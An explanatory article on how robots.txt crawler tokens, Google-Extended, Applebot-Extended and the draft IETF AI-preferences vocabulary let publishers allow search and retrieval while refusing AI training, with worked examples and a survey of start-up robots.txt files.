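# Machine-readable permissions that separate AI retrieval from AI training

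## Crawling, indexing, retrieval and training as separate uses

Machine-readable permissions are short statements that website owners and authors publish, in a form software can read, about how others may use their content. Such a statement, called a signal, expresses a wish but blocks nothing by itself. Site owners have published signals for search engines since the 1990s, but many now want to let companies list an article in search results, or cite it with a link, without letting them train an AI model on it. The early signals could not express this distinction. In October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a common way to refuse training, as Cooper explained in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (2026).

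Whether software can apply separate permissions for retrieval and training depends on what a company does with an article after fetching it. A crawler can easily read a permission signal when it fetches the article, but most uses come later, in other systems and sometimes at other companies.

### One article, several uses

Suppose a regional newspaper publishes an article about a new flood barrier. A crawler, a program that automatically requests pages and follows the links on them, downloads the text and pictures. A search engine then indexes the page, which means storing a record of it so that the search engine can find it and link to it. Google treats crawling, indexing and serving results as three stages and notes that some pages don't make it through all of them. If the article does, someone who searches for the flood barrier sees a link to the newspaper.

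A day later, someone else asks an AI assistant when the barrier will open. The assistant may now retrieve the article, which means finding and fetching content to answer a query. Grounding means giving that content to a generative model so that its answer draws on it. Neither step changes the model itself. In the version of grounding that Google offers to software developers, the model determines from the prompt whether a search could improve the response. If so, it generates one or more search queries, processes the results and returns an answer with a list of the queries, web results and sources. Google's search engine can also generate several related queries from one question, which Google calls query fan-out, so the article may be found through a query the user never typed and used in the answer.

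Some assistants also request a page directly in response to a user, rather than on a scheduled crawl. Companies differ on whether a site owner's rules apply to these user-triggered fetches. OpenAI warns that those rules may not apply to its ChatGPT-User agent, since a person started the request. Anthropic lets site owners refuse the equivalent agent, Claude-User.

In training, the developer puts the downloaded article into a dataset with many other documents and uses the dataset to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Keller and Thomson (2026) define training as "Using an asset to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model", where an asset is a digital file or stream of data. Their paper, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, is a working draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical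 standards. Their definition leaves out models that only rank or classify, although the word "training" ordinarily covers those too. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, also changes parameters and so counts as training.

A trained model can answer the question about the barrier without searching. In Google's developer service, such an answer lacks the list of sources that a grounded answer has, and the newspaper gets no link.

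Search and training overlap because search engines also train models. A site can opt out of the AI answers in Google Search, but Google may still use its pages to help its systems understand the language of queries and of the web. Keller and Thomson's draft deliberately counts model training as "search" when the resulting model is used only to select pages and direct people to them. A publisher who allows search but refuses AI training may therefore still be allowing some kinds of machine learning.

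### When one fetch serves several uses

If each use had its own crawler, a publisher could allow the search crawler and block the training crawler. Anthropic comes close to this, with ClaudeBot for training, Claude-SearchBot for search and Claude-User for users' requests. With other crawlers, the same download is often used for several purposes.

The clearest published account of a shared fetch is Apple's. Its crawler, Applebot, collects a page, and Apple may then list the page in the search features of Siri, Spotlight and Safari. It may also give the text to its AI models as up-to-date context for answers, which may include links, and it may train its foundation models (large general-purpose models) on the same text. Each use has its own control:

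- To stay out of the crawl, the owner disallows Applebot in robots.txt, the file in which a site lists its rules for crawlers.
- To stay out of AI answers, the owner adds a tag called nosnippet to the page.
- To stay out of training, the owner disallows a further name, Applebot-Extended.

Apple uses a site's Applebot-Extended rule only to decide what it may do with pages that Applebot has crawled. Applebot-Extended does not crawl websites itself. A newspaper that disallows Applebot-Extended and tags its pages with nosnippet will still see Applebot in its server logs, and its articles can still appear in Apple's search results.

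Applebot-Extended is a product token, a name in robots.txt that identifies a company's crawler or its use of crawled content. OpenAI has separate tokens for search (OAI-SearchBot) and training (GPTBot), and a site can allow either without the other. Where a site allows both, OpenAI may crawl it once and use the results for both purposes. A publisher cannot infer from the number of logged visits what OpenAI did with the pages.

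Google uses a single token, Google-Extended, to control both the training of future Gemini models and grounding in the Gemini app and Vertex AI, its cloud service for developers. The token has no crawler of its own and does not affect whether a site appears in Google Search. The newspaper therefore cannot use the token to refuse Gemini training while still allowing grounding in those products, which is the separation many publishers want.

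An AI developer may also train on the article without ever visiting the newspaper's site. In *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL*, Nottingham and Krishnan (2026) summarise a September 2024 meeting held by the Internet Architecture Board, a body that advises on the internet's long-term design. They report that it is very common for search engine operators to also train AI models, and for AI developers to train on crawl data from third parties. A developer using third-party data will know of the newspaper's signal only if the third party recorded it and passed it on, or if the developer checks the site.

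### Why the difference matters to a publisher

Participants at that workshop saw search crawling as an exchange in which publishers let search engines crawl their sites and get readers in return. Several participants said that AI training offers nothing comparable, and some regarded AI as hostile to publishers because it can take traffic away from their sites.

Retrieval falls between the two. In its guide for website owners, Google promises "prominent, clickable links" to the pages that support an AI answer, so the newspaper has a chance of being visited. How often readers follow those links is harder to establish, because Google's report to site owners on their appearances in its AI answers shows impressions but not clicks, according to PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising. Google also warns in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* that sites which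 opt out of its AI search features will receive no traffic or impressions from them.

The two uses also differ in how far a publisher can reverse an earlier decision. OpenAI says its search systems need about 24 hours to adjust to a change in robots.txt. Once an opt-out takes effect, new search answers leave the site out, though it can still appear as a navigational link. Opting out doesn't affect answers that users have already read, and the publisher can opt back in just as easily.

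For training, Anthropic describes a refusal as a signal to exclude the site's "future materials" from its training datasets. If a newspaper disallows ClaudeBot in March, that statement gives it no assurance about articles Anthropic collected in February, let alone about a model already trained on them. Developers can leave an article out of the next dataset, but removing its influence from an existing model is harder because, according to Nottingham and Krishnan, inference (running a trained model to produce output) uses the whole model, and nobody can identify a particular input's contribution.

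This makes conditional permissions hard to apply to training. A publisher might let a model train on its articles provided that nobody uses the model for military purposes, or for commercial ones. A general-purpose model cannot apply such a condition article by article when it answers a question. Its developer must either leave out the articles or train a separate model for each combination of conditions, and ten independent yes-or-no conditions would make 1,024 combinations. Search and grounding avoid much of this problem because the operator still handles each article separately and can check its permission before using it.

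Workshop participants worried that an opt-out system lets developers use any content that carries no signal, including pages written before their authors had heard of large language models. A signal that a publisher adds later does not affect models already trained on the page.

### Three questions to ask of any signal

A reader can classify an unfamiliar signal by asking whom it addresses, what it attaches to and which use it specifies.

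A permission can apply to one crawler, one company or everyone. A product token such as GPTBot applies only to OpenAI, so a publisher who relies on product tokens has to keep a list of them and add to it whenever a new company appears. The October 2026 proposal adds a policy token, a name in robots.txt that covers a type of use by any participating company.

Whether a signal still applies to a copy depends on what the signal is attached to. Most signals are location-based, which means they apply to a web address, such as a whole site, a path within it or a single page. If another website republishes the flood-barrier article, the newspaper's robots.txt does not apply there. A work-based signal is attached to the file or to the work itself, and its designers intend it to apply to every copy. Attachment also affects who can set the signal. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*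 (2026) points out that rightsholders cannot always influence the robots.txt file of the site that carries their work. A freelance photographer whose picture illustrates the article is in that position. Even the site's owner may not have chosen the signal, since some hosting providers add an AI opt-out to their customers' robots.txt by default. *Who sets the consent signal?* (2026) counts those files separately for that reason.

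A signal can apply to a broad or narrow use. *Who sets the consent signal?* divides opt-outs into those that cover only training and those that also cover search and assistants. Other proposals are much more detailed. One version of a file called ai.txt has separate terms for actions such as describing, rephrasing and translating. The workshop participants generally agreed that a complex vocabulary is unlikely to succeed.

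The main families compare as follows.

| Family of signal | Whom it addresses | What it attaches to | Which use it names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product tokens in robots.txt, such as GPTBot | One crawler or one company | Site or path | Whatever the company has assigned to the name |
| Policy token of October 2026 | Every participating company | Site or path | Training |
| Usage vocabularies, such as Content-Signal and the IETF draft | Everyone | Usually site or path | Separate categories, such as training and search |
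| Search-engine controls, such as nosnippet | Search engines that support the control | Site, page or part of a page | Excerpts and AI answers |
| TDMRep, a protocol for reserving rights over text and data mining | Everyone | Site or path | Text and data mining (automated analysis of content, AI training included) |
| Metadata inside a file | Everyone who handles the file | File | Whatever the metadata standard defines |
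| Registry entries | Everyone who consults the registry | Work | Whatever the registry records |

The last column needs some care, because a company may apply a signal more broadly than its name suggests. The policy token names only training, but Google will also apply it to Gemini grounding, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*. Cooper finds it notable that the proposal has no matching token for search, given that its backers account for almost the whole web search market.

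### Signals and access barriers

Martijn Koster, then at the British software company Nexor, proposed robots.txt in February 1994 after crawlers had overloaded servers with rapid requests (Rijo, *Explaining robots.txt*, 2026). It was meant to manage crawlers' visits and did not cover what their operators did with the pages afterwards.

Even for crawler visits, robots.txt is only a request. The current standard, the IETF's *RFC 9309* (2022), states that its rules "are not a form of access authorization". Keller and Thomson also write that preferences "are not a security mechanism", and they leave open whether a recipient should follow one. The law may require a company to follow a preference, but the signal cannot technically enforce compliance.

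An access barrier, such as a login page, a paywall, a CAPTCHA (a test meant to tell people from programs) or a network block that rejects requests from certain addresses, will keep a crawler out whether or not the crawler's operator agrees, at least until someone finds a way around it. Anthropic makes separate commitments that its robots will honour the directives in robots.txt and that they will not attempt to bypass CAPTCHAs.

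Barriers are stronger than signals but less precise. A network block stops a request before the page is put to any use, so it cannot separate search from training where one request serves both. If the newspaper blocks Applebot at its server, Apple can no longer crawl new articles for either training or search results. The workshop participants called this kind of loss "collateral damage" and expected more of it as publishers turned to blocking and paywalls.

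Anthropic advises against relying on blocking IP addresses to opt out, because a blocked crawler cannot read the site's robots.txt. Apple has a label that publishers can use alongside a paywall. A labeled page can still appear in search results, but Apple will not use its content as context for AI answers. The label does not cover training, so a newspaper with a paywall that also wants to keep its content out of Apple's models must still disallow Applebot-Extended.

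## Permissions by crawler name in robots.txt

A robots.txt file lists crawlers and the paths on a site that they may or may not request. It has no field for the purpose of a visit. AI companies have worked around this by using different crawler names for different purposes. The effect of a rule depends on how crawlers match the names and on what each company decides a name covers.

### How a crawler reads the file

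The IETF standard, RFC 9309, describes what a crawler should do before it requests a page:

1. The crawler requests the file from a fixed place, /robots.txt at the top level of the host. If the server redirects it, the crawler should follow at least five redirects in a row, even to another host, and apply the rules it finds to the host where it started.
2. It looks for a group that contains its product token. A group is one or more User-agent lines followed by Allow and Disallow rules. Capital letters make no difference here, so "gptbot" matches GPTBot. If several groups name the crawler, it combines their rules.
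3. If no group names it, the crawler uses the wildcard group, which has an asterisk in place of a name. If the file has no wildcard group either, no rules apply.
4. Within its group, the crawler compares each rule's path with the path of the page, starting from the first character. The longest matching rule decides. If an Allow rule and a Disallow rule tie, Allow wins, and if nothing matches, the crawler may request the page.

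A crawler follows the wildcard group only if no other group names it, so a site owner who adds a group for one crawler can lift restrictions by accident. Suppose the newspaper uses a wildcard rule to keep every crawler out of /drafts/, then adds a group for OAI-SearchBot, OpenAI's search crawler, that restricts only /subscribers/. OAI-SearchBot now ignores the wildcard group and is allowed to crawl the drafts.

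The longest-match rule lets an owner make exceptions. In an example from Google's crawler documentation, a site disallows /archive but allows /archive/1Q84, so a crawler may request that page and nothing else in the archive, whichever rule comes first in the file. Since a rule matches the beginning of a path, "Disallow: /news" also covers /newsletter. Paths are normally case-sensitive, unlike crawler names.

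A crawler may keep a copy of robots.txt, normally for no more than 24 hours, instead of fetching it again before every page. A newspaper that disallows a crawler at noon may therefore still see it the next morning.

When a crawler cannot get robots.txt, its permissions depend on the error. If the server returns a code in the 400s, such as 404 for a missing or deleted file, the crawler may request anything on the site. If the server returns a code in the 500s, or the network fails, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits. After a long failure, for which the standard suggests 30 days, it may treat the file as missing or keep using an old copy. Because 403 ("forbidden") is in the 400s, a firewall that returns it for robots.txt can unintentionally let the crawler proceed as though the site had no rules.

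The standard's general rule for codes in the 400s lets a crawler continue, but Google treats code 429, which a server sends when it receives too many requests, as a server error, as Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Corrects How Googlebot Interprets robots.txt Specifications*. When a network failure or a fault in the domain name system stops Google from reaching the file, it generally stops crawling the site and does not use a saved copy. Google said in December 2026 that its crawlers already behaved this way and that only the documentation was wrong.

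### From names to purposes

The robots.txt standard recommends that a crawler's identification string describe its purpose, but it doesn't require a separate name for each purpose. AI companies began using separate names in 2023. OpenAI introduced GPTBot, a training crawler that sites could disallow by name, in August, and Google announced Google-Extended on September 28, according to *Explaining Google-Extended* (Rijo, 2026).

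*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO* (Mehri, Ebadi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the main tokens by use. The table follows that grouping and adds two user-triggered agents from Google's documentation. A dash means the paper lists no token for that use.

| Company | Training | Search | User-triggered | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPTBot | OAI-SearchBot | ChatGPT-User | OAI-AdsBot |
| Anthropic | ClaudeBot | Claude-SearchBot | Claude-User | anthropic-ai (an older token) |
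| Google | Google-Extended (also grounding) | Googlebot | Google-Agent, Google-GeminiNotebook | GoogleOther, Google-CloudVertexBot |
| Apple | Applebot-Extended | Applebot | – | – |
| Perplexity | – | PerplexityBot | Perplexity-User | – |
| Meta | Meta-ExternalAgent | – | Meta-ExternalFetcher | – |
| Amazon | – | – | – | Amazonbot |

Mehri and colleagues looked up the rules for Amazonbot but did not place it in any of their three AI groups. They also count CCBot and Bytespider as training crawlers. CCBot belongs to Common Crawl, a non-profit that publishes a free archive of web pages. Bytespider belongs to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. Its label is the least certain because ByteDance has not documented the crawler's purpose.

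Anthropic makes the broadest commitment. It says all three of its current bots, including Claude-User, honour robots.txt. It also supports Crawl-delay, a non-standard line that sites use to ask crawlers to slow down. Apple honours rules for both of its tokens.

Google distinguishes three classes of client. Its common crawlers, such as Googlebot, always respect robots.txt when they crawl automatically. Special-case crawlers work under an agreement between a site and a Google product. AdsBot, for instance, ignores the wildcard group with the ad publisher's permission. Google says its user-triggered fetchers "generally ignore robots.txt rules". These include Google-Agent, introduced in March 2026 for AI agents that navigate websites and act on a user's behalf. A newspaper's rule for Google-Agent is therefore unlikely to have any effect.

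Until December 9, 2025, OpenAI's documentation said that robots.txt rules applied to all three of its main agents. PPC Land's *OpenAI revises ChatGPT crawler documentation with significant policy changes* reports that OpenAI then removed ChatGPT-User from that statement. Sites that had already disallowed ChatGPT-User lost OpenAI's assurance that it would follow the rule, even though their robots.txt files had not changed.

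### Tokens without a crawler

Most tokens in the table belong to a program that requests pages, and rules for those tokens apply before the program requests a page. Rules for Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended apply after a page has been fetched. For example, Googlebot fetches a page if the rules for Googlebot allow it, and Google then uses the rules for Google-Extended to decide what else it may do with the copy. Google describes this as using the token "in a control capacity".

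According to Rijo, Google-Extended covers training and grounding only for certain products. It covers the training of future Gemini models for the Gemini app and the Gemini service on Vertex AI. It also covers grounding that uses Google's search index, both in the Gemini app and in Grounding with Google Search, a Vertex AI feature for developers.

The Google-Extended token does not affect a page's ranking in Google Search. It also does not affect AI Overviews, the generated summaries in Google's search results, or AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Those features depend on the rules for Googlebot and on separate search controls. A newspaper that disallows Google-Extended can therefore disappear from grounded answers in the Gemini app and still supply material for an AI Overview on the same question.

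Google has revised its description of the Google-Extended token. In 2023, Google's *An update on web publisher controls* offered publishers a choice about whether their sites "help improve" Bard, as the Gemini app was then called, and the company's AI services for developers. In April 2025, after feedback from publishers, Google rewrote the text to name training and define grounding. Google added a separate page explaining what the token covers on November 24, 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Publishers who had disallowed Google-Extended in 2023 kept the same two lines in their robots.txt files throughout these revisions.

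The standard gives these tokens little support. Gary Illyes of Google, one of its four authors, says that robots.txt covers crawling and not how companies use the content, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google's Illyes*. Google-Extended uses robots.txt syntax, but it affects training only because Google has promised to honor it. Site owners can't check that promise in their server logs, because no request arrives under that name. To keep the promise, after fetching pages Google has to track which ones the rule covered.

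A robots.txt rule against GPTBot covers training as well as crawling. OpenAI treats the rule as a statement that it should not train its foundation models on the site's content. This matters for pages that OAI-SearchBot has fetched, which OpenAI could otherwise reuse for training.

Whether a site allows Applebot-Extended can depend on the software that reads the file. Mehri and colleagues used a parser that matches the beginning of a name, so on five sites that had no group for Applebot-Extended, it applied the group for Applebot. A strict reading of the standard compares whole tokens. If a site disallows everything in its wildcard group but admits Applebot by name, it permits Apple to train on its pages when the parser matches only the beginning of the name, and refuses when the parser compares whole tokens.

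### A file that admits search and refuses training

The newspaper with the flood-barrier article could publish the following file. It allows search crawlers and user-triggered agents everywhere except the drafts folder, and disallows training on everything except press releases.

```
# Search and user requests
User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
User-agent: ChatGPT-User
User-agent: Claude-SearchBot
User-agent: Claude-User
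User-agent: PerplexityBot
User-agent: Googlebot
User-agent: Applebot
Disallow: /drafts/

# Training
User-agent: GPTBot
User-agent: ClaudeBot
User-agent: Google-Extended
User-agent: Applebot-Extended
User-agent: Meta-ExternalAgent
User-agent: CCBot
User-agent: Bytespider
Disallow: /
Allow: /press/

# Everyone else
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
```

The rule for /drafts/ appears twice because crawlers in the top group ignore the wildcard group.

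The top group names OAI-SearchBot. Its only rule, /drafts/, does not match /news/flood-barrier, so the crawler may fetch that article, and OpenAI may show it in ChatGPT's search results. The rule against GPTBot should keep the copy OAI-SearchBot fetches out of OpenAI's training.

Googlebot may fetch the same article for the same reason. Google then looks up Google-Extended, which is in the training group. The article's path matches "Disallow: /" but not "Allow: /press/", so Google should not train future Gemini models on the article or use it to ground answers in the Gemini app. Google may still list the article in Search and draw on it for AI Overviews.

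If GPTBot requests /press/opening-day, both rules in its group match, "/" with one character and "/press/" with seven. The longer rule applies, so GPTBot may fetch the press release and OpenAI may train on it. The flood-barrier article matches only "/", so GPTBot may not fetch it.

A robots.txt file applies only to the host it is on. If the newspaper keeps its archive on a separate subdomain, it needs another file there, as Anthropic reminds site owners.

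### Whether sites use the distinction

Mehri and colleagues measured how often young companies separate search from training in this way. They randomly sampled 600 websites from 2,752 business software, fintech and developer-tool companies in the directory of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. On October 7, 2026, they requested each site's robots.txt once and worked out which rule applied to each of 22 tokens on six common paths, such as the home page, the pricing page and the blog. They counted a crawler as blocked if the file disallowed it from at least one of the six paths. They set the parsing rules and categories beforehand, but kept that plan in their own repository instead of filing it with a public registry.

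They obtained a usable result for 569 sites, including 73 that had no robots.txt at all.

| What the site does | Sites (of 569) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Names no AI crawler | 467 | 82.1% |
| Names at least one AI crawler | 102 | 17.9% |
| Blocks at least one AI training crawler | 18 | 3.2% |
| Blocks a training crawler and leaves all AI search crawlers open | 15 | 2.6% |
| Blocks at least one AI search crawler | 3 | 0.5% |
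| Blocks a search crawler and leaves all training crawlers open | 0 | 0% |

Very few of these companies distinguish between AI search and training, but 15 of the 18 that refuse training do not block AI search crawlers. In 15 of the 18 cases, the file also names the training crawler it blocks, which makes an accident less likely but does not prove a deliberate choice, since a template can supply the names.

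The counts for GPTBot suggest that many sites name AI crawlers to welcome them. GPTBot appears by name in 98 files, but only 11 sites block it on any of the six paths, so at least 87 sites name it without blocking it there. Sites block Bytespider (15) and CCBot (13) more often, and neither crawler brings them visitors from a well-known AI assistant.

A young software company wants people to find its website, which is mostly marketing and documentation, so it has little reason to block any crawler. Rijo cites a December 2025 count of 100 leading British and American news sites by BuzzStream, which sells public-relations software. It found that 62% blocked GPTBot, 75% blocked CCBot and 46% blocked Google-Extended. Those figures show that news publishers refuse training far more often than start-ups do, but not how many publishers left search crawlers open. The start-up study's four authors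 have a commercial interest in the subject, because they founded a company that sells measurements of visibility in AI answers. They have published the site-by-site results without the companies' names, so others can recompute the main figures.

### The limits of a list of names

A site owner can block by name only the crawlers they know about. Google's own robots.txt lists 41 AI crawlers to keep them out of Google Maps (Rijo, 2026, *Google blocks 41 AI crawlers from Maps in its own robots.txt*). Few newspapers have the staff to maintain such a list, and even a diligent owner depends on companies to publish their crawlers' names. On November 23, 2026, Google added a dozen crawlers and fetchers to its documentation, explaining that they were not new but that site owners had been asking about them. The October 2026 policy token is partly a response to this problem.

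A crawler that the list omits is allowed by default. If a start-up launches a new training crawler, the newspaper's wildcard group will apply to it, and that group disallows only the drafts. The newspaper could instead disallow everything in the wildcard group and allow chosen crawlers by name, but this would also block every new search engine, web archive and research project until someone added it to the file. AI search crawlers may already be blocked this way. Mehri and colleagues put all three sites that block them in an "ambiguous" category, and their example of an ambiguous block is a wildcard rule that applies to every crawler the file does not name.

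Crawler names also fail to separate uses when a company assigns several uses to one name. Google-Extended covers both training and grounding, and Googlebot serves both ordinary search results and the AI features in Google Search. The problem is harder with CCBot, because Common Crawl collects pages for other people to download. A newspaper that blocks CCBot keeps its new articles out of an archive that linguists and historians use, as well as AI developers. If it allows CCBot, its robots.txt cannot limit what each of them does with the copy.

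## Permissions by type of use in the IETF vocabulary and Content Signals

A site owner who lists crawlers by name has to update the list for every new company. A signal that specifies the type of use instead would apply to any company that reads it, including new ones. The IETF's AI Preferences (AIPREF) working group has been drafting a vocabulary for such signals since January 2025. Cloudflare, which delivers and protects websites, has a similar vocabulary called Content Signals.

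The AIPREF working group has not agreed on its vocabulary. Version 08, which Keller and Thomson posted in September 2026, carries a notice that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS" of the group, in whole or in part. A newspaper can already publish a line in the draft's syntax, but the next version could change what the line means.

### Three categories and three values

The vocabulary has three usage categories, each with a short label:

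- AI training (`train-ai`) means using content to change the learned parameters of a generative model.
- AI use (`ai-use`) means giving content to a generative model as input, unless the user provided the content directly. Grounding belongs here.
- Search (`search`) means using content in an application whose main purpose is to select items and direct people to them.

Each search result must link directly to where the application got the content, and any excerpt must help people judge whether the result is relevant. An application may translate an excerpt or read it aloud, but it may not summarise the page.

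A site can set `y` or `n` for as many categories as it chooses. Software that reads the statement marks each category as allowed, disallowed or, if the site left it out, unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a company should treat an unknown category, so one company may treat it as allowed and another as disallowed.

Small mistakes also produce "unknown". Only `y` and `n` are valid values, so `train-ai=no` leaves the training preference unknown. A capital letter in a label prevents the software from reading any of the line, so every category in it becomes unknown. If a site repeats a label within one line, the last value counts, so `train-ai=n, train-ai=y` allows training.

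A company may also find several separate statements about the same content, perhaps from the site and from the photographer. It then combines them category by category:

1. If any statement disallows the use, the use is disallowed.
2. If none disallows it and at least one allows it, the use is allowed.
3. If no statement covers it, the value is unknown.

The most restrictive statement therefore applies, but a contract can override it. If the newspaper has licensed its archive to one AI developer, that developer can probably rely on the licence even though the newspaper's public signal disallows training.

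### One statement, four uses

Suppose the newspaper attaches `train-ai=n, search=y` to its article about the flood barrier. Under version 08, four common uses come out as follows.

| What a company does with the article | Category that decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a ranking model that it uses only for search | Search | Allowed |
| Trains a generative model for a chatbot | AI training | Disallowed |
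| Gives the article to a generative model to write a summary on a results page | AI use | Unknown |
| Shows a link with an excerpt | Search | Allowed |

The ranking model is allowed even though the newspaper refused AI training. The AI training category covers only generative models, and permission to search covers any processing inside the search application, including model training, as long as the company uses the models and their outputs only for search. If the company later put the same model into a chatbot, it would no longer meet that condition, but the newspaper could not see this from outside.

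The search category overrides the other two because search engines now depend on AI models. Without the override, a search engine that follows `train-ai=n` might be unable to rank the article, and the newspaper would have to choose between refusing AI training and appearing in search results. As written, the override also means that a site that publishes `train-ai=y, search=n` allows training in general but refuses the training of models for search.

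The summary does not count as search because the draft explicitly excludes summaries, with or without a link. Writing one means giving the article to a generative model, which is AI use. The newspaper has refused to let a company train the summarising model on its article, but its statement does not say whether the article may be given to that model to write a summary. The newspaper has to add `ai-use=y` to allow this or `ai-use=n` to refuse it.

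A publisher who wants to be in search results and AI answers but not in training data would write `train-ai=n, ai-use=y, search=y`. This comes close to "you may cite this, but you may not train on it", except that the AI use category, unlike search, doesn't require a link. An assistant could draw on an article without naming the publisher and still be within the permission. At an April 2026 meeting in Toronto, a participant suggested letting publishers opt in to generative features only where attribution and links are guaranteed (IETF, *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes*, 2026), but version 08 doesn't include this option.

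The exception for content that the user provides directly is also unsettled. If a reader uploads a saved copy of the article to an assistant, the AI use category does not apply. If the reader pastes the article's web address and the assistant fetches the page, whether the category applies depends on what "directly" means, which Keller and Thomson list as an open issue. If pasting an address counts as providing the content directly, `ai-use=n` will not cover the fetch. Participants in Toronto worried that people could get around a site's controls this way. Nate Hake put three test scenarios to the IETF mailing list on August 31, 2026, and two weeks later version 08 still left the question open.

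### Attaching the statement to a page

A separate draft explains where a site should put the statement. Illyes and Thomson (2026), in *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP*, define two places: an HTTP header, which is a line of information that a server sends along with a page or file, and a new kind of rule in robots.txt. Both use the name Content-Usage. The newspaper's robots.txt could contain this group:

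```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Content-Usage: train-ai=n, search=y
Content-Usage: /press/ train-ai=y, search=y
```

The Allow and Disallow rules control what a crawler may fetch, while the Content-Usage rules state what its operator may do with the content afterwards. As with the older rules, the longest matching path applies, so a company may train on the press releases but not on the flood-barrier article. The longer rule replaces the general one, so the rule for press releases has to repeat `search=y`. Otherwise, the newspaper would have expressed no preference about search for them.

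Crawler names still matter because a Content-Usage rule applies only to the crawlers its group covers. The newspaper's earlier file named OAI-SearchBot and Googlebot, so neither crawler would apply a Content-Usage rule under the asterisk, and the newspaper would have to repeat the rule in every group. In *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, Kelley proposes a policy token that puts the type of use in the User-agent line instead of in a new rule.

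In their draft, Illyes and Thomson attach no preference to pages that a crawler may not fetch. OpenAI treats a block on GPTBot as a refusal of training as well, but a block does not have that meaning in the draft. If a developer gets a copy of a blocked page from someone else, the newspaper's Content-Usage rules don't apply to training on that copy.

The header and robots.txt can disagree. Suppose robots.txt contains `train-ai=n, search=y`, but the newspaper's publishing software sends the flood-barrier article with the header `train-ai=y, ai-use=n`. A crawler that reads both should combine them:

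| Category | robots.txt | Header | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI training | Disallowed | Allowed | Disallowed |
| AI use | Unknown | Disallowed | Disallowed |
| Search | Allowed | Unknown | Allowed |

A header can therefore tighten a site-wide rule but cannot relax it. An editor who wants to release one article for training has to add a robots.txt rule with a longer path that matches the article. If two Content-Usage rules in a group have the same path and conflict, the stricter one applies, unlike in a tie between Allow and Disallow, where Allow applies.

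The header applies to the content of one delivery, while the robots.txt rule applies to an address. A program can also send the header when it uploads a file, so the newspaper's freelance photographer could attach a preference to a picture. The newspaper's server could pass that preference on to later visitors, but only if someone had updated it to do so. The draft describes preferences embedded in files or kept in registries as useful additions but does not define either.

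A crawler applies the version of robots.txt that is current when it fetches a page. If the newspaper adds `train-ai=n` in March, the refusal does not apply to a copy fetched in February. It takes effect only after the crawler fetches the new robots.txt and then fetches the article again. The signal at the time of fetching sets the stated terms for that copy, and the company has to store that signal with the copy for its training team to see it months later. Version 08 also has a disputed passage about transferring preferences along with a trained model.

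The attachment draft will amend the robots.txt standard if the IETF approves it. Its current version, 05, is dated August 19, 2026, and came out after the previous version expired. It will expire on February 20, 2027, unless a new version replaces it. The working group planned to send both drafts for approval in August 2025 but later moved the date to August 2026, according to the group history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*. Version 08 of the vocabulary draft came out a month after the second deadline, still without consensus.

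### How the categories changed

By June 2025 the working group had reported that it was nearly finished (IETF, *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers*, 2025). A formal last call for objections then failed, and by November the group was "back to square one" (IETF, *Session Summary*, 2025). Participants disagreed about which uses deserved their own category.

| Version | Date | Categories |
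|---|---|---|
| 03 | Before the Zurich meeting | Automated processing, AI training, generative AI training, search |
| Zurich proposal | October 2025 | Foundational model training, AI output, search |
| 05 | December 1, 2025 | Foundation model production, search |
| 06 | April 28, 2026 | AI model training, search |
| 07 | August 19, 2026 | AI model training, search |
| 08 | September 14, 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

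The early drafts arranged uses in a hierarchy with automated processing at the top. A preference about automated processing applied to every narrower use unless the site set a different one. A newspaper could have refused automated processing but allowed search, which would have ruled out every other use, including any invented later.

Suresh Krishnan defended the catch-all in June 2025, saying it would let site owners opt out of everything and then allow only the uses they understood, according to the IETF's *AIPREF Working Group Interim Meeting* (2025). Another participant wanted a category broadly equivalent to text and data mining, to match the term in EU copyright law. Opponents worried about unintended effects, since so broad a refusal would also cover uses the site owner had never thought about. The catch-all was gone by version 05, and version 07 also dropped the rule that let a general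 preference apply where a specific one was missing. Under the current draft, a site can refuse only the uses on the list.

Uses of content by a trained model proved even harder to define. An early IETF draft had a category called AI inference for any content that a trained model takes as input. After talks in London in the summer of 2025, the editors kept a similarly broad category and later renamed it "ai-use", although Open Future (2026) describes the two positions on it as irreconcilable. Keller works at Open Future, so its accounts come from inside the process. Version 03, which the group took to Zurich, had no such category.

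In Zurich, participants from AI developers that also run search engines argued instead for defining uses by what a system shows to people, because knowing how a system processes a page internally does little to show whether it replaces a visit to the site. Open Future's *Evolution of the AI preference vocabulary during the Zürich interim meeting* describes two rounds of the negotiation.

In the first round, a small drafting team kept the training categories and added "AI output", which covered anything an AI system generates from a page and presents to its users. Search became a narrower category within AI output. A search result had to give the page's location and could show only verbatim excerpts. This let a site refuse AI output in general but still allow links and quotations.

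Participants soon noticed that permission to show a page in search results would be of little use if the site had refused the training that search depends on. A representative of a search company confirmed that even traditional search needs AI training on the pages in its index. In the second round, the team therefore included the necessary training in both the AI output and search categories. Participants disagreed on what "search" means, so for part of the meeting they called it "Lederhosen" instead. The team left a separate category, foundational model training, without an exact definition.

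Nobody raised a fundamental objection in Zurich, but version 05 omitted AI output. In March 2026, the chairs told the wider standards body that they had removed many contentious terms and were aiming for a minimum viable product, according to IETF minutes (2026). Search remained in version 05 and every later version, although the group rewrote it in April. AI use returned only in September.

### What each side wanted

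Publishers mainly wanted control over AI answers. In Toronto, two participants said that crawling for retrieval was replacing traditional search traffic and reducing referrals to small publishers. They also complained about answers that damage a publisher's reputation, such as "Frankenstein recipes" and incorrect travel itineraries. The IETF minutes mention data on referrals but give no figures, so they are better evidence of publishers' priorities than of how many referrals they lost. EDRLab, a digital-publishing organisation, expected most publishers to allow search anyway. A comment on its site asked why the group was spending so much time on search while leaving AI input aside.

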